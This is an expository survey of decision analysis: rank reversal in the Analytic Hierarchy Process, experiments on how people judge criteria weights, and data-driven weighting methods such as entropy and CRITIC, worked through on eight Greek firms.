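Multiplying the scores instead of adding them removes the problem. Barzilai and Golany, in *An Axiomatic Framework for Aggregating Weights and Weight-Ratio Matrices*, recommend a weighted geometric mean, in which the analyst raises each score to the power of its criterion's weight and multiplies the results. Halving every alternative's score on C21 then reduces every total by the same percentage, so A2's total is 1.12 times A1's with or without A3.

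Saaty and colleagues call it absurd that, in a product, a small score on a minor criterion can produce a larger factor than a big score on a major one. This matters little, because only the ratio between two alternatives' factors on the same criterion affects their order. Their stronger objection is that when the criteria are parts of a real total, such as several costs in dollars, the correct answer is the sum, which a product does not reproduce.

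### What the weights refer to

Schoner tests the methods on a problem with a known answer. A house's value is the sum of what its location, size and condition are worth. House A is worth 20 + 5 + 5 = 30, house B 4 + 10 + 1 = 15, and house C 20 + 2 + 8 = 30. If the list contains only A and B, the locations are worth 24 in total, the sizes 15 and the conditions 6. Weights in the ratio 24 : 15 : 6 correctly make A worth twice as much as B.

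Adding house C changes the totals to 44, 17 and 14, so the weights must change too. An analyst who keeps the old weights gets 0.39, 0.25 and 0.36 for the three houses, instead of 0.40, 0.20 and 0.40. Schoner concludes that the question "which is more important in house choice, location or size" has no answer in the abstract. He would ask judges to compare the total value of the listed locations with the total value of the listed sizes.

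Every repair depends on knowing which alternatives the judges had in mind when they set the weights. The repaired totals for A1, A2 and A3 assume that the judges considered only A1 and A2. A judge who gave the same weights after looking at all three would be right to rank A1 first, and the analyst would then have to adjust the weights if A3 were removed.

Peng, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) show, without intending to, how much this matters. They start with one alternative and equal weights on three criteria, then add the other alternatives one at a time, adjusting the weights at each step. Starting with A puts B ahead of A by 67 to 63, while starting with B puts A ahead of B by 28 to 18. They take this as proof that adjusting the weights fails to prevent rank reversal. But equal weights for A alone mean that A's performances on the three criteria are equally valuable, and equal weights for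 B alone mean the same about B's. These are different judgments, so they need not lead to the same ranking.

In practice, judges often compare the criteria without any alternatives in mind. Holder notes that in the British Airways study, the people who compared the criteria were not necessarily those who compared the systems. An analyst cannot use any repair to work out afterwards what such weights referred to.

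### The dispute

The argument over rank reversal began when Belton and Gear (1983), in *On a short-coming of Saaty's method of analytic hierarchies*, added a copy of the leading alternative to a decision. The next table shows their example, which has three equally weighted criteria. The added alternative, D, is either an exact copy of the leader, B, or a near copy that scores 8 where B scores 9.

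| Alternative | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 | Total without D | Total with exact copy | Total with near copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 9 | 8 | 0.451 | 0.365 | 0.370 |
| B | 9 | 1 | 9 | 0.470 | 0.289 | 0.301 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.079 | 0.057 | 0.058 |
| D | 9 or 8 | 1 | 9 or 8 | | 0.289 | 0.271 |

B ranks first until D is added. Then A ranks first, because D takes a large share of the total on the two criteria where B is strong. Belton and Gear proposed dividing by the best score on each criterion instead of the total. That works here because D is a copy of B, so adding it cannot raise the best score on any criterion.

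Saaty and Vargas (1984), in *The legitimacy of rank reversal*, replied with an example in which Belton and Gear's method also reversed a ranking. They argued that a change in the set of alternatives can be a good reason to change the order. Belton and Gear answered in 1985 that Saaty and Vargas had misunderstood their method, in which the weights have to change along with the scores.

Patrick Harker and Luis Vargas objected that D was only a copy of B, so James Dyer, of the University of Texas, used the near copy instead, and A still overtook B. Peng and colleagues object that a ratio of 9 to 8 is not on Saaty's scale. However, the reversal still occurs under two of their three ways of replacing that ratio with a permitted value, and the third makes A and B tie before D is added.

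Dyer (1990), in *Remarks on the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, called AHP's rankings arbitrary. He blamed the principle of hierarchic composition, which assumes that judges can set the weights on the higher levels of a hierarchy independently of the lower ones. Nearly all published applications of AHP had relied on this principle. Dyer proposed combining AHP with multiattribute utility theory, which scores each alternative on a fixed scale instead of against the others. He accepted AHP's pairwise comparisons for the criteria, as long as the weights and the scores referred to the same range of alternatives.

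Harker and Vargas defended AHP's foundations in 1987, in *The Theory of Ratio Scale Estimation*. According to Zalkind's *Justified and Unjustified Rank Reversal in Decision Aid Methodologies* (2008), they said in their 1990 reply to Dyer that utility theory allows rank reversal too. This can happen if analysts keep the weights fixed while the range of scores changes, as when firm G fell from third place to last after firm H left. Swing weighting avoids this because analysts reset the weights when the range changes. Zalkind adds that Saul Gass, who has written in AHP's defence, seems to have accepted in 2005 that utility theory with swing weights does not have the problem.

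Harker and Vargas also accepted that hierarchic composition is valid only if the criteria weights do not depend on the alternatives. Otherwise, they said, analysts should use Saaty's supermatrix, a larger calculation that lets the alternatives influence those weights. Schoner thought this conceded too much. The condition holds only if location is worth the same multiple of size in every house, and then a single criterion would be enough to rank them. In house A, location is worth four times as much as size, but in house B size is worth 2.5 times as much as location, so the condition fails.

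### When a reversal is legitimate

In *Rank and the Controversy About the Axioms of Utility Theory* (1991), Saaty complained that Dyer had not made clear what he meant by "arbitrary". Saaty also described an exercise in which groups using different methods had less than two hours to rank 19 toasters. Only the AHP group finished, and four of its top five matched those of the consumer magazine *Which?*. This shows that AHP can be quick and sensible, but not whether adding another toaster would change the order of the original 19.

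Saaty's main argument was that people sometimes reverse their preferences for good reasons. One of his examples comes from a 1974 paper by Ruth Corbin and A. A. J. Marley. A woman slightly prefers hat A to hat B until the sales clerk finds a second hat identical to A. She then buys B, because she does not want to meet someone wearing the same hat. Saaty gave style a weight of 0.4 and rareness 0.6, and in his calculation the top-ranked hat changed from A to B. But he also changed the judgments of rareness, rating the two hats equal at first and B six times as rare as A after the copy appeared. Any method would then reverse the order, including division by the best score.

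His example about staff is harder to dismiss. Susan is better than Jack at everything except computing, which the company badly needs, so it prefers Jack. It then hires John, who can also use computers, though not as well as Jack, and now prefers Susan because Jack's skill, though unchanged, is less scarce.

Schoner answers that anyone who cares about scarcity should make it a criterion. Saaty and colleagues reply that such a criterion would make each alternative's score depend on all the others, which contradicts the independence that rival methods assume. Ordinary AHP reduces the value of a skill as more people have it, but it does so in every decision, whether or not scarcity matters. Schoner imagines someone who prefers tennis to golf as a summer activity. If that person adds hiking and rates it the same as tennis on every criterion, AHP may rank golf first, although they would rather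 play tennis or hike.

In another of Saaty's examples, product A has five times the quality of product B, B is three times as good on price, and A leads by 0.542 to 0.458. Adding C, which matches A's quality but costs more, puts B ahead of A by 0.379 to 0.338. Saaty says that C makes A look overpriced. But in the same paper he cites a marketing strategy in which a $300 product becomes more attractive than a $150 one after the seller introduces a $1,000 product similar to the $300 one. The more expensive version helps the product it resembles in the marketing case but hurts it in the AHP calculation.

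Both sides accept some reversals. In a story by Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, a diner in an unfamiliar restaurant orders salmon because he does not trust the kitchen with a steak. The waiter then mentions that the restaurant also has snails and frogs' legs. The diner hates both, but he takes them as a sign of a good restaurant and switches to steak. Schoner agrees that the switch is reasonable, because the diner has learned something about the cooking. The diner would not switch back if the frogs' legs ran out, whereas ordinary AHP restores the old order when the added option is removed.

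Zalkind proposes a similar test, in which the analyst lets the decision maker reconsider every judgment after the new alternative appears. If no judgment changes and the method still reverses the order, the reversal is unjustified. By this test, the reversal of A1 and A2 is unjustified unless the decision maker had a reason to change the weights.

Defenders of AHP gradually moved towards their critics' position. *Ideal and Distributive Synthesis*, a help page for the decision software Comparion, dates the ideal mode to a 1993 working paper by E. H. Forman and says it was added to the AHP program Expert Choice. The mode's basic step, dividing by the best score, is the one Belton and Gear had proposed ten years earlier. Saaty later accepted, in *Rank from Comparisons and from Ratings in the Analytic Hierarchy/Network Processes*, that independent alternatives must keep their order when others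 are added or removed, unless this adds or removes criteria and changes judgments.

AHP has kept the original method, now called the distributive mode, for decisions in which scarcity or uniqueness matters. *Some Comments on Saaty's AHP* (1995) similarly argues that rank reversal does not invalidate the method but makes it necessary to identify the situations it suits. That leaves the choice of mode to the user. Saaty and colleagues report that the two modes usually give the same ranking, except when there are copies or near copies. When the rankings differ, the choice can decide the outcome, as in Schoner's example of a committee that ranks applicants to a business school. If the committee rates applicants against fixed standards, applications that arrive on the second day cannot change the order of those from the first. If it compares applicants with one another, the later applications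 can change that order, so whether some students get in may depend on which of the two permitted procedures the committee used.

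## How accurately people judge weights

The consistency ratio can show that a judge's answers conflict, but not whether they are right. Checking that requires a problem with a known answer, so Saaty first tested his method on things that people can measure.

### Distances and brightness

One of Saaty's 1977 tests compared six cities in pairs by their distance from Philadelphia, using judgments based on experience of air travel. The table shows each city's share of the total distance next to its weight from the comparisons.

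| City | Miles from Philadelphia | Actual share | Weight from the comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo | 7,449 | 0.361 | 0.397 |
| Cairo | 5,729 | 0.278 | 0.263 |
| London | 3,658 | 0.177 | 0.164 |
| San Francisco | 2,732 | 0.132 | 0.116 |
| Chicago | 660 | 0.032 | 0.033 |
| Montreal | 400 | 0.019 | 0.027 |

The weights put the cities in the correct order, and none is off by more than 0.036, although Montreal's is about 40 per cent too high. Some of the individual judgments were much less accurate. Tokyo was judged to be 3 times as far away as Cairo, but the true ratio is 1.3, and the weights give 1.5. Tokyo is almost 19 times as far away as Montreal, but the scale stops at 9, and the weights give about 15. In both cases the other comparisons brought the weights closer to the true ratios, which supports Saaty's decision to ask about every pair.

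The brightness experiment with four identical objects gave even closer results. The objects stood 9, 15, 21 and 28 yards from the light, and the light reaching an object decreases with the square of its distance. Holder, who describes the objects as chairs and the judges as children sitting beside a floodlight, had three objections. The next table shows what the weights should have been according to the first two.

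| Distance (yards) | Judged weight, closer trial | Inverse square | Inverse fourth power | Perceived brightness, exponent 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| 15 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.26 |
| 21 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.18 |
| 28 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.14 |

Holder's first objection is that the light travels to the chair and back, so it should weaken with something nearer the fourth power of the distance. This is true of the total light that reaches the eye from a chair, but a surface does not look dimmer as the viewer walks away from it. The inverse square is therefore a fair standard if the children judged how bright the chairs' surfaces looked.

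The second objection, that the eye does not respond in proportion to the light, is stronger. The psychologist S. S. Stevens found that perceived brightness grows as a power of the light's intensity, and Saaty quotes exponents of 0.25 to 0.5. With an exponent of 0.5, the nearest chair should have had a weight of 0.43. Saaty suggested that people may have "compensated" for distance. If so, they reported the physical light rather than their sensation of it, which is hard to reconcile with his later defence of the 1-to-9 scale as a measure of sensations.

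Holder also pointed out that the distances happened to suit the scale. The farthest chair was about 3 times as far from the light as the nearest, so the correct ratio of brightness was 9.7, just above the top of the scale. A child who called the nearest chair "absolutely" brighter than the farthest got nearly the right number, whatever the child meant by the word. Holder concluded that the experiment showed little more than a correct ranking.

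Later tests with known answers gave conflicting results. Five studies found AHP more accurate than direct estimates for quantities such as the areas of shapes and a country's consumption of different drinks. But Schoner and Wedley found in 1989 that it was less accurate than a simple rating method.

### Importance has no known answer

*Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory* (Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei, 2026) distinguishes estimation tasks, which have a true value, from valuation tasks, which do not, and puts weights in the second group. The importance of profitability relative to market share, for example, depends on who is deciding and on how widely the firms differ on each, while the distance from Philadelphia to Tokyo is the same whoever judges it.

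Judging distances well takes some knowledge of geography and the ability to express ratios in Saaty's terms, but only the second skill helps in judging the importance of criteria. Good results on physical quantities therefore show that the arithmetic can recover weights people already roughly know, not that people have such weights in mind for criteria. Researchers have had to test importance weights indirectly, by checking whether different methods agree and whether the results match what people choose.

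### Different methods give different weights

Schoemaker and Waid (1982), in *An Experimental Comparison of Different Approaches to Determining Weights*, asked 70 people to evaluate hypothetical college applicants on two admission test scores, school grades and extracurricular activity. They set weights for each person using five methods: AHP, dividing 100 points among the criteria, trade-offs between criteria, a statistical analysis of the person's overall ratings, and equal weights. They also had each person compare 20 pairs of applicants directly, to test how well each set of weights predicted these choices.

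The weights differed systematically between methods, but on average most methods predicted the choices about equally well. The exception was equal weights, which did clearly worse.

Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1997), in *On the convergence of multiattribute weighting methods*, ran a larger experiment over the internet with 407 people, mostly students. Each person named three jobs or careers they were really considering, chose two to five criteria, and weighted them by five methods in random order. The table shows how many times more important the top criterion was than the second, and the largest ratio between any two criteria for people who had five. Ranges cover groups that used different versions of AHP.

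| Method | What the person does | First criterion to second | Largest ratio, five criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| AHP, 1-to-9 scale | Compares every pair | 3.8–3.9 | 7.1–7.4 |
| AHP, balanced scale | Compares every pair | 2.2–2.4 | 5.6–6.5 |
| SMART | Gives the least important 10 points and rates the others upwards | 1.5–1.8 | 6.2 |
| Direct weighting | Gives each criterion any number | 1.3–1.6 | 3.9 |
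| Swing weighting | Gives the most important improvement 100 points and rates the others downwards | 1.2–1.5 | 3.5 |
| Trade-off | Adjusts one of two imaginary jobs until both are equally good | 1.4–1.6 | 4.8 |

When the same people weighted the same criteria, they gave their top criterion almost four times the weight of their second using ordinary AHP, but less than one and a half times the weight using swing weighting. Changing the numbers that AHP assigns to its verbal ratings removed much of the difference.

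Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen blame the limited set of numbers that people use. With swing weighting, 62 per cent gave only multiples of ten. They also argue that people chose AHP's phrases without thinking about the numbers, because they found each phrase equally common on both scales. But their counts show that people adjusted somewhat. Phrases stronger than "strongly more important" made up 30 per cent of answers on the 1-to-9 scale and 45 per cent on the balanced scale, where the same phrases stand for smaller ratios.

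All the methods put the same job first for 69 per cent of people and gave the same full ranking for 56 per cent. With only three jobs to rank, that is moderate agreement. People were about equally satisfied with the results of each method, so satisfaction does not help in choosing a method.

### Whether AHP matches people's choices

In *Does AHP help us make a choice?*, Ishizaka, Balkenborg and Kaplan (2010) gave 21 students at the University of Exeter £15 each to buy one of five boxes of chocolates and keep the change. The students ranked the boxes after tasting them, again after entering their comparisons in an AHP program, and a third time after seeing the program's ranking. The analysis excludes two students who did not taste the chocolates.

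In 61 per cent of comparisons, AHP's ranking was identical to the student's own or differed only by a swap of two neighbouring boxes. Six students moved closer to AHP's ranking after seeing it, and none moved away. But students' final rankings were closer to the ones they gave just before seeing AHP's in ten cases, and closer to AHP's in three.

Taste took 43 per cent of the weight on average, which made the test easier because a dominant criterion leaves less room for error in the other weights. It is also unclear why the students moved towards AHP's ranking. They may have noticed something they had overlooked, as some wrote afterwards, or they may have trusted the computer.

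In *Are multi-criteria decision-making tools useful?*, Ishizaka and Siraj (2018) repeated the design with 145 people, who ranked five campus coffee shops for a £10 voucher. Each person used one of three programs, based on AHP, SMART or MACBETH, a method in which people compare differences in attractiveness. The average weight for good location was 18.5 per cent with AHP, 20.4 per cent with SMART and 38.8 per cent with MACBETH. The shops' average scores did not differ significantly between the programs.

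Ishizaka and Siraj count AHP as having helped 31 people and failed 13. Seven of the 31 cases are doubtful. In six, the person's first ranking was as close to the final one as AHP's was, and in the seventh, AHP only reproduced the first ranking. Without these seven, the count is 24 to 13, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in ten.

### Whether revising the answers helps

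Most people in these experiments had a consistency ratio above the usual limit of 0.1. Only 31 per cent of the chocolate buyers met the limit, as did 8 of the 45 AHP users who reported their ratio in the coffee-shop experiment. The researchers did not ask the chocolate buyers to revise their answers, but AHP still came close to most of their rankings.

In *Are inconsistent decisions better?*, Linares Llamas (2009) had 18 graduate students compare cars in pairs, then used a program to remove the contradictions from their answers. Most of the students said the new ranking did not represent their preferences any better. He concluded that the effort to remove contradictions may not be worthwhile.

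Antoniades and Ishizaka (2014), in *Experimental evaluation of the effectiveness of an interactive inconsistency correction*, let people revise their own answers, because Saaty did not intend a program to change them without asking. Their 31 participants compared five ways of travelling from Portsmouth to Gatwick airport, and then five British cities by their distance from Portsmouth. An analyst pointed out the most inconsistent answer first, and the participant could change it or leave it. Participants then chose among the original ranking, the revised one and one that a program had corrected, without knowing which was which.

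For the travel question, 22 people remained in the comparison. Nine preferred the revised ranking, seven the automatic one and six the original, about what chance would produce. For the distances, 13 of the 18 people who had revised something preferred the revised ranking, a result just short of the usual standard of statistical significance.

The distances also had a correct answer. The original ranking was closest to it for 20 of the 31 people, the revised one for nine and the automatic one for two. Antoniades and Ishizaka concluded that revision was not justified. However, 13 people had changed nothing, so their original and revised rankings were identical. If all 13 are among the 20, then among the people who did revise, the original ranking was closest for seven and the revised one for nine, which favours neither.

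Ishizaka and Siraj went further, claiming that their results invalidate the 0.1 limit on the consistency ratio because AHP helped inconsistent people as much as consistent ones. But only 3 of the 34 people in that analysis met the limit, too few for a comparison. The experiments give little reason to think that forcing the ratio below 0.1 improves the weights, though checking consistency can still be useful because a large conflict between answers can reveal a miswritten one.

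### When the range of a criterion changes

A criterion's weight in a weighted sum should rise and fall with the range of its scores. Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, found that people adjust their weights less than this requires. The researchers measured the adjustment with an index that is 1 for full adjustment and 0 for none.

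*The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* (Monat, 2009) collects the results of eight studies. The index averaged 0.34 in von Nitzsch and Weber's study and in a later one by Gedenk and Sattler. In Gregory Fischer's 1995 experiments, it varied greatly with the question people were asked. It was 0.12 when they rated importance directly, 0.62 with swing weighting, and between 0.63 and 0.78 with trade-offs. One study from 1990 did find a relatively strong response to the range.

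Monat's car-buying example shows how this can lead to a bad choice. The buyer puts 70 per cent of the weight on price and 10 per cent each on fuel economy, performance and style. The three cars cost $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100, and the most expensive is best on everything else. Min-max scaling stretches the $200 difference across the full scale, so the cheapest car wins by a wide margin. Full adjustment would cut the weight on price to about 18 per cent, and the most expensive car would win easily. With the adjustment typical of swing weighting, price would keep 51 per cent of the weight, and the cheapest car would still win, by 5.07 to 4.94.

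The Greek firms need a smaller correction. When firm H left and the equal weights stayed fixed, the value of a point of market share fell from 25 points of return to 17. If people adjusted the weights by the average amount, about a third of the full correction, it would be just under 20.

The standard AHP question asks about importance without mentioning ranges, so it resembles the kind of question with the lowest index. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen showed the ranges to some AHP users, whose weights did not differ from those of the other users. They could not tell why, because all the users had already worked with the ranges in an earlier step.

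Monat would avoid the problem by fixing the ends of each scale in advance, at the best and worst values the buyer can reasonably imagine. For a television, the price scale might run from $4,000 to $6,000, whichever models are on the list. The importance weights then refer to a fixed range, but the buyer must still have that range in mind when setting the weights.

Asking people for trade-offs has its own bias. Sun and colleagues had 336 people weight three criteria for choosing an apartment by comparing each criterion with one reference criterion. The choice of reference significantly changed the weights. Using both the most and the least important criteria as references reduced the effect.

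### When a criterion is split

People tend to give a criterion more total weight when an analyst divides it into parts. Experiments by Katrin Borcherding and Detlof von Winterfeldt, and by Martin Weber and colleagues, documented this splitting bias in 1988.

AHP's scale can produce a large effect of this kind. Suppose an analyst replaces the Greek firms' market share with two equally important criteria, their shares of sales to hospitals and to pharmacies. The judge had called profitability strongly more important than market share (5) and productivity weakly more important than market share (3). If the judge uses the same two phrases for each half, the weights become 0.56 for profitability, 0.25 for productivity and 0.095 for each half of market share. The total weight on market share rises from 0.105 to 0.19, and the consistency ratio is only about 0.02.

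To keep the total the same, the judge would have to double the ratios to 10 and 6. The scale does not go up to 10, and few people would think to change their words this way.

A hierarchy prevents this version of the problem because the two halves, as subcriteria under market share, divide its weight of 0.105 between them. But the judge may still rate market share higher after seeing that it has several parts, so the analyst should check whether the weights change when the hierarchy changes.

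### How far to trust the firms' weights

The judge's weights of 0.637 for profitability, 0.258 for productivity and 0.105 for market share depend partly on the method. If the same judge had used swing weighting and given profitability 100 points, productivity 80 and market share 50, the weights would have been 0.435, 0.348 and 0.217.

With min-max scores, both sets of weights rank A, B, C, E and D first, in that order, and H last. They differ only in the order of F and G. But a point of market share is worth about 4 points of return on capital under the first set and about 12 under the second.

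An analyst can therefore have some confidence in a ranking that stays the same under this kind of change, as the top five places do here, but much less in the sizes of the weights. If the decision depends on the rate of exchange itself, as when a firm is deciding how much profit to give up for a larger market share, the analyst should ask the judge about that trade directly.

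## Calculating weights from the data

Data-driven methods give a criterion more weight the more it separates the alternatives, and no weight if all the alternatives tie on it. Nobody has to answer questions, and anyone who applies the same formula to the same decision matrix gets the same weights.

The analyst usually normalises the scores, calculates one number for how much each criterion separates the alternatives, and divides each number by their sum so that the weights add up to 1. The methods differ mainly in how they measure this separation. The calculations below start from the min-max scores of the eight Greek firms.

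### Standard deviation

The simplest measure is the standard deviation, which shows how far the scores typically lie from their average. With *m* alternatives and normalised scores *r*<sub>ij</sub>, the formulas for criterion *j* are

*s*<sub>j</sub> = √( sum of (*r*<sub>ij</sub> − average of column *j*)² / (*m* − 1) )

*w*<sub>j</sub> = *s*<sub>j</sub> / (sum of all the *s*)

The firms' profitability scores average 0.461. Firm A is 0.539 above the average and firm H is 0.461 below it, while the other six are much closer. The squared distances from the average add up to 0.554. Dividing by 7 and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of 0.281. The same steps give 0.344 for market share and 0.383 for productivity. Dividing each standard deviation by their sum, 1.008, gives weights of 0.279 for profitability, 0.341 for market share and 0.380 for productivity.

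Profitability comes last even though returns run from −34.6 to 61 per cent. Min-max scaling removes the size of that range and keeps only the firms' relative positions within it. Five of the eight firms have profitability scores near the middle, between 0.40 and 0.58, whereas the productivity scores include two at the top and several near the bottom.

### Entropy

Entropy weighting treats a column of scores as a total that the alternatives divide among themselves. First, each score becomes a share of its column's total:

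*p*<sub>ij</sub> = *r*<sub>ij</sub> / (sum of column *j*)

The entropy of the column is then

*e*<sub>j</sub> = −(sum of *p*<sub>ij</sub> × ln *p*<sub>ij</sub>) / ln *m*

where a share of zero contributes nothing. Entropy is 1 if all the shares are equal and 0 if one alternative has the whole total. A low entropy therefore means an uneven column, and the weight depends on the distance from 1:

*w*<sub>j</sub> = (1 − *e*<sub>j</sub>) / (sum of 1 − *e* over all criteria)

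The next table gives the firms' shares and the results.

| Firm | Profitability | Market share | Productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.271 | 0.045 | 0.288 |
| B | 0.157 | 0.000 | 0.289 |
| C | 0.144 | 0.094 | 0.133 |
| D | 0.124 | 0.166 | 0.058 |
| E | 0.113 | 0.138 | 0.116 |
| F | 0.110 | 0.212 | 0.020 |
| G | 0.081 | 0.179 | 0.096 |
| H | 0.000 | 0.167 | 0.000 |
| Entropy | 0.902 | 0.898 | 0.819 |
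| 1 − entropy | 0.098 | 0.102 | 0.181 |
| Weight | 0.258 | 0.267 | 0.475 |

Productivity gets almost half the weight because firms A and B together have 58 per cent of the column total. Its standard deviation is only 11 per cent larger than that of market share, but its entropy weight is 78 per cent larger, because entropy depends on where the scores lie as well as how far apart they are. Most firms score high on market share, so the column total is divided fairly evenly, whereas most score low on productivity, so a few high scorers have most of the total. Mukhametzyanov points out that a criterion gets more weight when its scores cluster towards the minimum, and calls the assumption that such a criterion is more informative very controversial.

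### CRITIC

CRITIC stands for "criteria importance through intercriteria correlation". It multiplies each criterion's standard deviation by a measure of its conflict with the other criteria:

*C*<sub>j</sub> = *s*<sub>j</sub> × (sum of 1 − *c*<sub>jk</sub> over the other criteria *k*)

Here *c*<sub>jk</sub> is the correlation between the scores on criteria *j* and *k*, which runs from −1 to 1. If two criteria rank the firms in the same way, the correlation is close to 1 and the term 1 − *c*<sub>jk</sub> adds almost nothing. If they rank the firms in opposite ways, the term can reach 2. Dividing each *C* by the sum of all the *C* values gives the weights.

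Among the eight firms, the correlation is −0.656 between profitability and market share, 0.812 between profitability and productivity, and −0.935 between market share and productivity. The calculation is:

| Criterion | Standard deviation | Conflict with the others | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profitability | 0.281 | 1.656 + 0.188 = 1.844 | 0.518 | 0.202 |
| Market share | 0.344 | 1.656 + 1.935 = 3.591 | 1.235 | 0.481 |
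| Productivity | 0.383 | 0.188 + 1.935 = 2.123 | 0.813 | 0.317 |

Market share gets the largest weight because firms that do well on it tend to do badly on the other two criteria. Profitability gets the smallest because it adds little information beyond productivity.

CRITIC's use of correlations gives some protection against counting the same thing twice. If an analyst enters productivity a second time under another name, the total weight on productivity rises from 0.475 to 0.644 with entropy weighting and from 0.380 to 0.551 with the standard deviation, but only from 0.317 to 0.397 with CRITIC. The increase is smaller with CRITIC because the two copies have a correlation of 1, so neither adds to the other's conflict.

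### Principal components and MEREC

Principal component analysis finds the combination of criteria along which the alternatives vary most. This combination is called the first component, and each criterion's contribution to it is its loading. *Data Balancing Strategies* (2025), a survey of ways to handle uneven data sets in machine learning, estimates each criterion's weight in two ways. The first estimate is the criterion's loading on the first component divided by the sum of the loadings. The second depends on how much the ranking changes when the criterion's weight is set to 0.10. The final weight comes from the geometric mean of the two. The first estimate makes sense only when all the loadings have the same sign. For the Greek firms, the first component accounts for 87 per cent of the variation, but market share has the opposite sign to the other two criteria. Dividing by the sum gives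 weights of 0.94, −1.00 and 1.06, so a larger market share would count against a firm. Ignoring the signs gives 0.31, 0.33 and 0.35, which are close to equal weights.

MEREC, short for "method based on the removal effects of criteria", measures how much each alternative's overall performance changes when a criterion is left out. Dong, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Methodologies for Ranking Alternatives*, write out the steps. For a criterion where more is better, the analyst divides the lowest score in the column by each alternative's score. The overall performance of alternative *i* is

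*S*<sub>i</sub> = ln(1 + (sum of |ln *n*<sub>ij</sub>| over the criteria) / *n*)

where *n*<sub>ij</sub> is the normalised score and *n* the number of criteria. The analyst recalculates *S* without each criterion in turn, keeping the same *n*, and adds up the changes across the alternatives. The weights are proportional to these sums. Logarithms require positive scores, so MEREC cannot handle the losses of firms G and H. For the six profitable firms it gives 0.285 for profitability, 0.543 for market share and 0.172 for productivity.

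### One table, different top criteria

For the eight firms, entropy weighting gives productivity the largest weight, 0.475. Weighting by standard deviation also puts productivity first, but only narrowly, while CRITIC puts market share first with 0.481. The criterion that counts most therefore depends on the formula, although all three formulas start from the same scores and the same principle.

The rates of exchange also differ. With min-max scores, a point of market share is worth about 26 points of return on capital under the entropy weights, 30 under the standard deviation weights and 59 under the CRITIC weights. None of these rates depends on what the firms' shareholders or managers have said about profit and market share.

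Dong and colleagues found larger differences when they compared equal weights, entropy, MEREC and two newer methods on data for 19 banks and seven financial ratios. The weight of the loans-to-assets ratio ranged from 0.018 to 0.181, a factor of ten. The weight of the equity-to-assets ratio varied least, but one method still gave it twice as much weight as another did.

### When the alternatives change

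Firm H cannot rank first under any positive weights, but removing it changes the data-driven weights because it had the lowest return and the lowest productivity. The table shows the effect of removing H, and then of also removing G, the other loss-making firm.

| Method | Firms | Profitability | Market share | Productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | All eight | 0.279 | 0.341 | 0.380 |
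| | Without H | 0.300 | 0.334 | 0.366 |
| | Without G and H | 0.320 | 0.317 | 0.363 |
| Entropy | All eight | 0.258 | 0.267 | 0.475 |
| | Without H | 0.397 | 0.246 | 0.357 |
| | Without G and H | 0.512 | 0.212 | 0.276 |
| CRITIC | All eight | 0.202 | 0.481 | 0.317 |
| | Without H | 0.222 | 0.469 | 0.309 |
| | Without G and H | 0.236 | 0.450 | 0.314 |

The entropy weights change most. Without firm H, the scale for return on capital starts at −6.1, and firm A's share of that column rises from 27 to 44 per cent. Profitability replaces productivity as the criterion with the largest weight, and a point of market share is worth 11 points of return instead of 26. Without G as well, profitability has almost twice the weight it had with eight firms.

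MEREC is also sensitive to single firms, because it measures every score relative to the lowest in its column. Among the six profitable firms, the lowest market share is firm B's 0.26 per cent. Without B, the lowest is A's 1.08 per cent, the weight of market share drops from 0.543 to 0.376, and profitability has the largest weight, 0.405.

Mukhametzyanov tested this more systematically. He took two sets of eight alternatives, scored on the same five criteria over similar ranges. He calculated weights for each set, for the first set with one alternative replaced by one from the second, and for all 16 alternatives together. He reasoned that if the weights described the criteria, they should be about the same each time.

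He gives the largest variation as 185 per cent for entropy, 52 per cent for CRITIC and 24 per cent for the standard deviation, but he did not calculate these figures with one formula. The 185 per cent figure is the ratio of the fourth criterion's entropy weights in two sets, 0.249 and 0.134, not the increase from one to the other. The largest percentage increase from any criterion's smallest weight to its largest is 86 per cent for entropy, 41 per cent for CRITIC and 24 per cent for the standard deviation. The order of the methods is the same, but the gap between them is smaller.

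Replacing a single alternative changed the weights less. CRITIC was the least stable method in this test, with a largest weight change of 0.035, compared with 0.026 for entropy and 0.022 for the standard deviation. The standard deviation was the most stable partly because min-max scaling gives every column the same range, which leaves the deviations little room to differ.

A change in one score can be enough. The first criterion in Mukhametzyanov's first set has scores between 71 and 85. Lowering one of the 85s to 72 hardly affects the standard deviation, and the weight based on it stays at about 0.21. The entropy weight rises from 0.146 to 0.196, because an alternative that held a large share of the column now holds almost none. (The paper prints 0.231 for the new weight, which its own formula does not reproduce.)

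### When the scale changes

Another common normalisation divides each column by its maximum. It works even for the firms' returns, because the highest return is positive, and it reverses the order of the standard deviation weights.

| Method | Normalisation | Profitability | Market share | Productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | Min-max | 0.279 | 0.341 | 0.380 |
| | Divided by maximum | 0.416 | 0.304 | 0.280 |
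| CRITIC | Min-max | 0.202 | 0.481 | 0.317 |
| | Divided by maximum | 0.313 | 0.445 | 0.242 |

The two normalisations give the same correlations, because shifting or stretching a column does not affect them, but different standard deviations. Returns vary greatly relative to their highest value, and dividing by the maximum preserves this information while min-max scaling removes it.

Entropy weighting is even more sensitive. Some analysts calculate shares from the raw scores, while others apply min-max scaling first. For the six profitable firms, raw shares give weights of 0.580 for profitability, 0.281 for market share and 0.139 for productivity. Min-max scaling gives 0.512, 0.212 and 0.276, so productivity now outweighs market share.

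In Mukhametzyanov's first set, the fourth criterion gets a weight of 0.612 from raw shares, 0.223 after min-max scaling and 0.081 after a rescaling that uses each score's distance from the best. The raw shares are so even that all five entropies lie between 0.980 and 0.999. The formula subtracts each entropy from 1 and sets the weights in proportion to the small remainders, so a difference of 0.02 in entropy is enough to give one criterion more weight than the other four together. Mukhametzyanov concludes that an analyst can manipulate the weights by choosing how to transform the data.

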